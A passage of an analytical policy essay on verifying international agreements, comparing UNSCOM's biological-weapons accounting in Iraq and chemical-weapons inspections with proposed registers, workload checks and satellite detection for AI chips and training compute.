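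The accounts worked much less well once UNSCOM tried to establish how much agent Iraq had made and whether any was left. In its final assessment, circulated in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), UNSCOM concluded that the balance for growth medium could not be verified. By then Iraq said that about 13 tonnes of the four main ingredients had gone into weapons agents. It had no records for most of this, and had instead calculated the medium used from an estimate of how much agent it made. UNSCOM also knew of at least 600 kg of imports that Iraq had not declared.

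Peptone, one of the four ingredients, shows what was wrong. Iraq's figures fit the formula for plutonium perfectly:

1,500 kg acquired − 45 kg used − 705 kg lost − 750 kg remaining = 0

Iraq's account of its growth medium balanced, but UNSCOM judged that Iraq had apparently chosen the figure for losses to make it balance. Iraq said that thieves had taken most of the lost peptone from a school where it was temporarily stored, and UNSCOM had reason to think this was untrue. When UNSCOM supervised the destruction of the leftover medium in 1996, many drums were open or wrongly labelled, so it could only estimate that the drums had held between 200 and 470 kg of peptone. Plutonium accountants can remeasure their stock, with an error of about 1 per cent, but bacteria had consumed much of Iraq's medium, and no later measurement could show how much.

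UNSCOM estimated that at least 2,160 kg of the four ingredients remained unaccounted for, including 520 kg of yeast extract, about 7 per cent of the amount Iraq had declared buying. The missing yeast extract would have been enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax spores, more than three times what Iraq admitted making. A small gap in the records could therefore hide an arsenal larger than the declared one. UNSCOM said it did not know what had happened to the medium.

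Politicians were less careful with the number. In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President George W. Bush said Iraq had not accounted for enough material to make over 25,000 litres of anthrax. After the invasion that March, searchers found no biological stockpile. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which led the search, learned that Iraq had decided in the 1990s to make its own growth medium, but found no direct evidence that Iraq had used such medium to produce anthrax. Import records, the firmest part of UNSCOM's accounts, would not have shown medium made in Iraq.

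Iraq also offers a rough test of how much of the difficulty is technical, because the same inspectors dealt with the same obstructive government over other weapons. UNSCOM accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported. The supplier provided serial numbers for engines and other parts, and inspectors dug up the remains of missiles that Iraq had secretly destroyed. For biological weapons, the 1999 assessment found "no firm basis for either side" of a balance between what Iraq had obtained and what had become of it. The comparison is imperfect, since Iraq denied the biological programme for longer and UNSCOM still hadn't accounted for some missile warheads. Even so, bad faith can't explain a gap this wide, because Iraq lied about the missiles too. Much of the gap is technical, because a numbered engine is easier to trace than a nutrient that bacteria consume as they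 multiply.

By 1998 the biological inspectors had resorted to keeping track of equipment. According to FAS, 11 inspectors were monitoring 91 sites and 1,335 tagged items. This could reveal whether a fermenter had been moved or put to a different use, and it set an upper limit on how much the known plants could make, but it could not show how much they had made. Iraq claimed that its fermenters had stood idle for long periods, partly for lack of spare parts. UNSCOM had evidence that the parts were available, but it had no production records to establish whether the fermenters had been running.

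An inspector who counts AI chips would also be tracking an input instead of the thing governments fear. Growth medium was a poor input to track because a weapons programme needed little of it, ordinary users bought it, and a state could make its own. Whether chips are better depends on how they compare on these points.

### The working group and the AI proposal

For two decades after 2001, the Convention's members discussed biology every year but did not negotiate on inspections. In 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the Convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. According to the United Nations (2026), the group's mandate covers "possible legally-binding measures".

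The group decides by consensus, so any one of the treaty's 189 members can block it. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), daily reports by the long-time observer Richard Guthrie, describes delegations refusing on the opening day of the August session to confirm several paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification, and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions. Guthrie thought export controls and sanctions were probably the hardest subject, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also found countries still deeply divided over transfers of materials and technology.

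By the end of August, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft, including almost all of the remaining passages on what future verification talks would cover. But agreement on each paragraph is provisional until the whole text passes, and on verification the draft mainly proposes another working group to continue the discussion.

In September 2025 President Trump suggested a different route, telling the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, written after the working group's December 2025 session, found that the American plans still had little detail and proposed a possible design. Software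 would compare members' yearly reports with scientific papers, patents, budgets and purchasing notices. The comparison might show that a laboratory had suddenly stopped publishing, or that a country was buying unusual amounts of equipment for work with dangerous germs. Human analysts would then decide whether to ask questions.

UNSCOM's experience suggests that such a system could be useful. A program that searched trade records for purchases out of proportion to civilian need might have flagged Iraq's 39 tonnes of growth medium early. But someone would still have had to go to Iraq to count the drums, and software cannot give anyone the right to enter a country. Of the 113 members that submitted yearly reports, 74 restricted access to them, leaving public reports from 39 countries, about a fifth of the membership. The software would therefore flag the most open governments most often, and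 a country would not include a secret programme in its report anyway. The voluntary one-year trial proposed in Georgetown Security Studies Review, which would use public information, seems a sensible scale for a tool that can identify what to investigate but cannot establish a violation.

The American proposal has had little visible effect on the negotiations. In Guthrie's reports from August 2026, AI comes up only when the chairman mentions its use in designing new viruses, and the American delegation spends its time on other matters.

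The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged delegates, who were still discussing how to strengthen verification, to reach consensus that week. Any recommendations they agree on will go to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that if they fail to agree, the whole process could implode and leave the members where they were in 2021.

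## Which properties of a technology make an agreement verifiable?

An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and a fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax. Both are dual use, meaning they have civilian and military uses. Many governments accept routine inspections of enrichment plants, but no treaty provides for routine inspections of vaccine factories. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces differences like this to two properties of a technology.

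Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. A foreign government can recognise a battleship from a distance because it has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, but a tank of bacteria looks the same whether its owner intends a military or a civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical features, by how states develop and deploy it, and by how fast someone could convert the civilian version into a weapon. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low.

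Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn about nuclear work and little else. Inspectors who check a drone factory for banned armed models could also learn how its other drones work and how many it could build in a war. High integration therefore makes each inspection more dangerous to the country being inspected. A technology that is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated is in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, where an agreement needs intrusive inspections that are too risky for either side to allow.

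### Enough monitoring, but not too much

The theory builds on a model in which one state might arm in secret and another watches it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, work out when the first state would keep its promise. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the condition is:

chance of exposure × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × gain from the new weapon − cost of secret arming

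The faster a secret programme can succeed, the closer the monitoring has to be. A programme is exposed if monitors catch it or if it succeeds, because the state then shows off its new weapon. Suppose the deal is worth 20, the weapon is worth 100, and a year of secret work costs 2 and has a 10 per cent chance of success. The expected gain from a year of cheating is 10 per cent of 100, minus 2, which is 8. Exposure would end a deal worth 20, so the chance of exposure must be at least 40 per cent to deter cheating. To reach that, monitors have to catch a third of the programmes that haven't yet succeeded. If the chance of success doubles and nothing else changes, they have to catch 87.5 per cent.

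Too much monitoring can also undermine an agreement. If inspectors learn enough about a country's defences, their own government may gain more from attacking, or from winning an arms race, than from keeping the agreement. An agreement with inspections is therefore possible only if deterring cheating requires less monitoring than that.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This conclusion depends on their assumption that unlimited access would expose any violation with certainty. The assumption is reasonable for missiles, but much less so for a vial in a freezer or a copied computer file.

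Iraq's conduct in the 1990s fits the model. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had suspended its weapons programmes because it expected the United States to use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The fear had some basis, since the United States reportedly collected its own intelligence through UNSCOM. The obstruction then convinced American analysts that Iraq still had something to hide.

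How much inspectors need to see also depends on which activity an agreement bans. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick, and a state can pass it off as tests of ordinary explosives, so inspectors would need access to many military bases to verify the second ban.

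### The dead zone

To test their theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Because some technologies changed over time, they divided the history into 29 episodes. They rated each episode high or low on both properties and compared the ratings with what negotiators achieved.

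Sixteen episodes involved technologies that are easy to recognise but widely used, such as aircraft and warships. States often limited these by relying on their own intelligence services or by restricting where inspectors could go. Long-range rockets since 1970 and early spacecraft were easy to recognise and not widely used. Six episodes involved technologies that were hard to recognise but had narrow military uses. The other five fell in the dead zone, where technologies are both hard to recognise and widely used: biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones, and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology produced a treaty, and it has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe count 23 episodes as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral.

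Nuclear technology is one of the six that were hard to distinguish but narrowly used. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspections to steal nuclear know-how, but they did not mention any risk outside the nuclear industry. Vaynman and Volpe add that West Germany also gained from openness, because inspections could show Moscow that West Germany had no secret bomb programme, which gave Moscow less reason to attack.

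Biotechnology once belonged to the same group. In 1925, when governments agreed not to use biological weapons in war, the civilian industry was small. The discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 eventually led to genetic engineering, and by 2000 regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs. Biological weapons remained a specialised military interest, but inspectors looking for them would now have to inspect an industry full of trade secrets. That, along with disputes over export controls and biodefence, made the inspection protocol harder to negotiate.

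The evidence for the dead zone is suggestive but thin. It comes from five episodes, and for motor vehicles Vaynman and Volpe record only that no agreement emerged, which might mean that few governments wanted one. Anyone rating these technologies also knows which negotiations failed, and that makes it easy to find obstacles in those cases.

The causes are also hard to separate. American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but in the 1970s the two countries agreed on limits without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the rockets. Missiles moved into underground silos, while space rockets continued to use open launch pads. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Both changes happened at around the same time, and Vaynman co-wrote both papers.

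### Are AI chips in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They argue that military AI will look like civilian AI, because the difference will lie in the code, and that armies and businesses will use AI in almost everything. They conclude that attempts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges, and suggest that states might do better to limit how they use it.

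This is a sensible prediction for a treaty that bans military AI. It does not settle whether inspectors could monitor AI chips, because Vaynman and Volpe studied only technologies that can serve as a weapon or carry one. They excluded components, such as microprocessors, and means of production, such as high-performance computers. In an appendix, they give both a "quick coding" of low distinguishability and high integration, which would place them in the dead zone. But they warn that counting such cases would overstate the effect of technology, since states had never seriously considered limiting them and had little reason to. Chips are therefore an untested case, and the rough coding is only a reason to expect difficulty.

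Inspectors checking declarations of large training runs would also have less need to tell military use from civilian use, because every run above a threshold would have to be declared whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option between the world wars, when the great powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles, both military and civilian. Inspectors would not have had to tell the two apart, but the economic cost would have been enormous. Declaring training runs would cost far less. Inspectors would still need to distinguish large training runs from other work done on the same chips, but that is a narrower problem than judging intent.

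High integration is harder to get around. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. Daley, who places training compute somewhere between missiles and biology, points out that the answers could also reveal how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises training. A rival could store the data and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley concludes that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach, because the inspected state has to assume that its rival will learn more from the same data.

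Negotiators have solved a smaller version of this problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Soviet officials refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. For the 1987 treaty, the United States proposed access to a single production plant and found a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, and they accepted that risk.

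An equivalent for a data centre would report only that no undeclared large run had taken place. Daley says it is conjecture whether such a system could withstand a hostile government.

### Inspecting chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention fits the theory poorly but is encouraging for AI. Chemical technology gets the same ratings as modern biotechnology: its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and it is little integrated into the armed forces but highly integrated into the economy. Sarin, a nerve agent, and ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound, are both clear, colourless liquids, and much of the equipment in a chemical plant can make many products. Yet the convention has 193 member states and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

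Like the biological treaty, the convention defines the offence by purpose. The text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. No inspectorate could monitor every chemical that fits this definition, so the convention has three schedules listing the ones inspectors should track. Each entry covers either a single chemical or a whole family.

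Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin and mustard gas, and their immediate ingredients, all of which have few peaceful uses. *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents* (2021) explains that Schedules 2 and 3 contain dual-use chemicals with legitimate applications. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, including phosgene, a First World War poison gas that is now an industrial raw material. A fourth category covers plants that produce large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals.

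The quantity of a chemical determines which plants must be declared and which can be inspected. According to NACWC, plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals can be inspected above a threshold of between 10 kg and 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical. The threshold for Schedule 3 and the fourth category is 200 tonnes. Declaration thresholds are generally a tenth of those for inspection. Each government sends detailed declarations to the OPCW every year, and inspectors then visit some of the declared plants to check the declarations, according to guidance from DESNZ, the British department responsible for the convention.

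None of these chemicals is as scarce as plutonium. The OPCW compares what a plant does with what the plant has declared, and does not need to account for every kilogram in the world. A threshold on training runs could work similarly, but only if a dangerous programme has to exceed it. Chemical weapons programmes meet this condition because they need tonnes of material, but the compute needed for a dangerous model is less certain and may fall.

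Negotiators had to protect secrets before governments would accept the system. Under the convention, inspectors can demand access to a suspected site, declared or not, but the host may "manage" that access by locking data in safes and covering sensitive equipment. Chemical companies were already used to inspections by their own governments.

Chemistry and biology had the same ratings but ended up in different zones, which Vaynman and Volpe explain by the attitude of each industry. By the 1990s chemical manufacturing was a mature business with relatively few secrets that would help a competitor, while biotechnology companies had new discoveries to guard. This explanation of the two negotiations is believable, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction. The two ratings aren't enough to predict which zone a new technology will end up in, so someone also has to judge how strongly its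 industry will resist. Leading AI companies look more like the biotechnology firms in this respect, because their training methods are new, valuable and closely guarded.

### Politics and general-purpose technology

Some strategists think the properties of a technology matter much less than the rivalry between the states that own it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite the strategist Colin Gray's argument that real limits between deeply opposed states are politically impossible. They expect China to sign an AI agreement only if it sees an advantage, and then to cheat. They also recall that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. Those governments lacked the will to respond, and no inspection system can create it.

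Political conditions can also make inspections possible even when a technology seems too hard to inspect. After the First World War, the victors sent inspectors into German factories, where many machines could produce both weapons and civilian goods. One firm, Rheinmetall, made artillery under cover of railway work. Germany had to tolerate repeated surprise visits because it had lost the war, much as Iraq did after 1991. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept inspections on those terms.

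But Gray's argument can't easily explain the 1987 missile treaty, which two hostile superpowers signed with intrusive inspections. In *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book that catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, Vaynman argues that political upheaval can open the way to such deals. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat has no reason to negotiate. If a new leader or a domestic crisis makes it less sure, an agreement may be worth the risk, provided that monitoring is close enough to catch cheating. Political change may create the opportunity, but the two sides can use it only if they can monitor the technology in a way both will tolerate.

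Dodge and Hochberg also object, in a section that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote, that it is a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. One model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein without any change that an inventory would record. They say the real competition is over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and that none of these is suitable for inspections or ceilings.

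The objection is strong against any agreement that limits what models can do or what people use them for, because an inspector who finds a model on a server can't tell whether someone will misuse it. The objection is weaker against an agreement on training runs, which would track industrial activity instead of weapons, much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material instead of warheads.

Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on chips being controllable to some extent, because they want the United States to deny China advanced chips. They concede that current export controls leak badly. Their position isn't contradictory, since stopping a sale is easier than monitoring chips that a rival already owns. But they assert that chip time cannot be inspected, and they don't examine any method for inspecting it.

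### Chips, weights and algorithms compared

Chips, weights and algorithms are alike on Vaynman and Volpe's two properties. All three are hard to classify as military or civilian, and all have uses across the economy. They differ in whether an inspector would have anything to count, which depends on how scarce the thing is, whether someone can copy it, and whether a violation keeps requiring the same amount of it over time.

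The table adds these three properties to the original two. The distinguishability and integration ratings for fissile material and pathogens come from Vaynman and Volpe, and those for chips follow the quick coding in the appendix. The ratings for weights and algorithms apply the same definitions.

| | Scarcity | Copyability | Distinguishability | Integration | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
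| Fissile material | High | None | Low | Low | High: a bomb still takes kilograms |
| Pathogens | Low once someone has a seed culture | High: they reproduce | Low | Low in armed forces, high in the economy | Low: production equipment has become smaller |
| AI chips | High for the most advanced | None: a factory must make each one | Low | High | Low: better methods reduce the number needed |
| Weights | High until someone leaks or publishes them | Very high | Low | High | No meaningful quantity: one copy is enough |
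| Algorithms | Low once known | Very high | Low | High | Low: researchers keep improving them |

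## Can AI chips and training compute be counted like uranium?

An AI chip is a manufactured object that has to be kept somewhere, uses electricity and gives off heat. While one developer is using its full capacity, nobody else can use it, and copying its software does not produce a second chip. In these respects a chip is far more like plutonium than like a germ or a file of model weights. Almost all advanced chips also pass through a few companies, which would give inspectors an advantage that the IAEA lacks.

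### Where the chips come from

*What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, describes the supply chain. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei are the largest designers. TSMC makes nearly all leading chips apart from Huawei's, and joins each one to its high-bandwidth memory, a fast, expensive component made mostly by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that etch the finest features onto silicon.

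The buyers are concentrated too. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. *AI chips*, Epoch AI's index of its findings, puts 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. An agreement between those two countries alone would cover about four-fifths of that compute.

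*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration makes it feasible to track every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the building where it will run. If tracking failed, governments could halt production by stopping only a handful of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. By contrast, a state can enrich uranium in a centrifuge plant that is fairly easy to hide.

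### The chips behind one large run

Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that Californian law already uses. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is rated at about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer who gets 40 per cent of that in practice has 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second from each chip. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so:

number of chips = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000

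At about 1,000 watts per chip, the cluster draws 32 megawatts (MW) continuously for three months, roughly the average consumption of 25,000 American homes. Less efficient chips make a run easier to notice because they draw more power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s and supplies its computing equipment with 170 MW, or about 2,100 watts per H100 equivalent. The same run there would draw about 67 MW. Epoch AI sized the site partly from satellite images, without permission to visit.

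The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, so the 32,000 in the example are about 0.16 per cent of the stock. One significant quantity of plutonium is a similar share of what Rokkasho would separate in a year at full capacity, but the measurement error there is much larger than that amount. Inspectors can count chips without such error because they are separate items. A chip account would instead fail by leaving out undeclared chips.

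The number also depends on the chip model. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the processors it makes with Google, with a combined capacity equal to 2 million H100s. About 13,000 of these processors would match the 32,000 chips in the example. A register therefore has to record each chip's performance, and analysts usually convert the total into H100-equivalents. Newer plutonium is no better than old plutonium, so an 8 kg limit needs no such adjustment.

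### Registers and declarations

The first step in verification would be a register that lists each chip, its owner and its location. No international register exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its own export controls. The checks cover where exported chips are, whether the buyer is legitimate, and whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement.

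Some location checks could work remotely. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a proposal in which a server at a known place sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. This could show that a chip has moved to another continent, but not which building it is in.

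Owners would then declare their sites, and inspectors would compare the chips in each building with the register. This step needs no new science. Countries might object to revealing where their data centres are, but Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He roughly estimated in 2023 that inspecting the data centres used for large-scale AI development would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. Factories have produced most of today's computing capacity since then, so the cost would probably be higher now.

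Baker also notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Nuclear safeguards covered only research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and Washington and Moscow inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. A chip register could likewise start with the largest sites of the five companies that own so much of the world's AI compute, and still cover a good part of that compute.

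### What the chips are computing

The most important difference between chips and fissile material is that counting chips doesn't reveal how they have been used. If all the plutonium is still in the store, nobody has made a bomb from it, but a full set of chips may have trained a forbidden model last month. Plutonium also gives off radiation that identifies it through the wall of a container, whereas a chip's heat reveals only that it is in use.

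Large AI companies have ordinary reasons to keep their chips in use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, drawing 1.9 gigawatts. It used them for research, for training and for serving around a billion people. A forbidden training run could use the same chips without changing the inventory.

Inspectors would therefore have to check the computing work itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides this into two tasks at known data centres: confirming that the owner has described the declared work accurately, and confirming that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. It suggests three kinds of technology for doing so:

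- Security features inside the chip could keep a record of its activity for confidential analysis. Some chips already have such features, but a government would have to trust that the supplier had not tampered with them.
- Devices on the network cables could intercept the data that chips exchange and look for differences from the declared work. Engineers could fit some versions to existing data centres.
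- Power meters and other sensors could help estimate how much computing a site did. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work on separate, secured computers, to see whether they got the same result, and check that all the declared work added up to the estimated total.

Adding up the work resembles an IAEA material balance, and it has a similar weakness at large sites, where a small percentage error can exceed the amount inspectors are trying to detect. The Horinger data centre has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so Colossus 2 must have about 1.16 million H100-equivalents. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, the site could complete the run of 10^26 FLOP in two and a half days and about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. An error of 1 per cent in inspectors' estimate of that yearly total would be one and a half times the size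 of the run.

More frequent accounting would expose a training run that took over the whole site for a few days. It would help much less against a run that used 1 per cent of the chips for eight months, because each month's discrepancy would be no larger than the accounting error. The problem gets worse as sites grow, and Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

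The best reply is that inspectors need not rely on totals. That slow run would still occupy more than 11,000 chips, which would have to keep exchanging data, and devices on the network would record the exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going into and out of a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. These records would be raw evidence of what the chips did, and inspectors would need other tools to check whether the owner's declaration was correct and whether the work was allowed.

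The three kinds of technology are much less mature than counting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds plausible answers to every problem it identifies, but expects that a determined state could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes needs special-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre and software that analyses the records, without revealing secrets, in a separate data centre that both sides have inspected. Their optimism is more credible because they assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that inspectors may have to check it, but it still depends on equipment that nobody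 has built and tested against a hostile government.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests comparing AI chips with the controlled ingredients for chemical weapons instead. This comparison fits how chips are used better than uranium does, because chemical inspectors also check declared activity at ordinary businesses and don't treat the presence of a dual-use chemical as suspicious. In one respect they have an easier task than chip inspectors would, since a sample can show which chemical a plant has made.

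### Looking for undeclared sites

A register and workload checks would cover only the sites inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that the methods for checking chip use involve a known, legitimate owner who cooperates. A government could do restricted research on a secret cluster, then use the results in a large, declared run elsewhere. Inspectors might catch this by reviewing the declared run for unfamiliar methods, but they would have to see some of a laboratory's most valuable secrets to do so.

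The larger a secret cluster is, the easier it is to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 10 MW for 10,000 H100s and analyze how the visible signs diminish as a site gets smaller. In the table below, the power and visible signs are based on their analysis, and the times assume the same 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second as before.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an analyst could see from above | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
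|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, odd on so small a building | 10 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 10 months |

The chance of detecting a secret training run depends at least as much on the treaty's compute threshold as on satellites. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a single site too small for satellites to recognise would need years to reach it, and its chips would be obsolete before it finished. If the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, as in one draft treaty, a site with 1,000 chips could reach it in a month.

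The evidence for the 10 MW boundary is limited. It comes mainly from one researcher's software for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed the few below. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that a state that deliberately tried might hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide. A site at the upper end could complete the run in about a month, leaving other governments very little time to respond.

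People may provide better evidence of a violation than buildings do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as ready to use, and staff interviews and national intelligence work both have long precedents. Nobody can say in advance how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A small secret cluster needs few of the builders, electricians and engineers that a large one does, so fewer people would know about it.

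The number of places to check also rises quickly as the limit falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. The upper figure is close to the number of places where the IAEA already works. The same estimate puts the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much electricity.

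### Training across many sites

Developers can also train one model at several places at once. Rahman cites an analysis which found that a network of 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts, is technically feasible. Inspectors could see such a network as easily as any other group of very large buildings, but they would have difficulty with a run spread over many small sites.

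In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, so they need extremely fast connections. With a family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. This greatly reduces the data they have to exchange. Rahman simulated such runs and concludes that sites too small to fall under any registration rule yet proposed could together exceed every compute threshold now in law or under discussion.

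Published runs are still far from that size. The largest of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a two-hundredth of 10^26. Rahman extrapolates efficiency from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to runs with far more, so the precise figures for the largest runs are very uncertain, as Rahman says. But Covenant-72B performed better than some of the original assumptions, and companies such as Google are developing these methods for their own reasons, so it would be unwise to design an agreement that assumes the methods will fail.

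Spreading a training run across several sites wastes computing power, and the waste grows with the number of sites. A developer would need more chips than for the same run in one place, which makes a register of individual chips more useful than a register of large buildings. Rahman expects that chip registers, whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work would together make these runs possible to monitor again. Watching internet traffic would probably achieve little. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many sites will work with hardly any loss of efficiency, and still think verification is possible, provided it covers small data centres as well as large ones.

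*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares splitting a training run among cloud providers with splitting bank payments to stay below a reporting limit. Banks can look for this because the money passes through them. Cloud companies could do the same for rented chips, but a developer that owns its chips has no intermediary to report it. Inspectors would depend on records of who bought those chips.

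### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Purchase records are already incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Its median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total and would be enough for 20 clusters like the one in the example. The difference between the low and high estimates would be enough for 40 such clusters. Epoch AI bases the figures largely on indictments and journalism, and its median is somewhat higher than other groups' estimates, though the ranges overlap.

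Smuggling on this scale is good evidence that chips get past an embargo, but weaker evidence about how well an agreement that China had joined would work. China has no duty to report these chips today. Under an agreement, it would have to declare them wherever they came from, and an undeclared cluster would itself be a violation. The United States would still have trouble checking the declaration, because it would have no reliable sales records to compare it with.

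A register could also be right about where a chip is but misleading about who controls it. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported in November that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers had Chinese owners. A location check would not flag a chip in California. The smuggling estimate also leaves out the computing power that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres, which American rules generally permit. Registers would have to record each chip's real owner and main users, as the buyer checks that Avellar and Grunewald examine are meant to do.

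China's own chips pose a different problem because they come from a separate manufacturing chain that TSMC's records do not cover. Huawei accounted for only about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated performance, after official Nvidia exports paused.

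The shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how fast Chinese chip production can grow. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Chinese production is therefore unlikely to overwhelm a register soon. But because China makes its own chips, a register needs China's consent and inspectors in Chinese factories, just as nuclear safeguards need access to every enrichment plant, not only the largest supplier's.

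### The chips already sold

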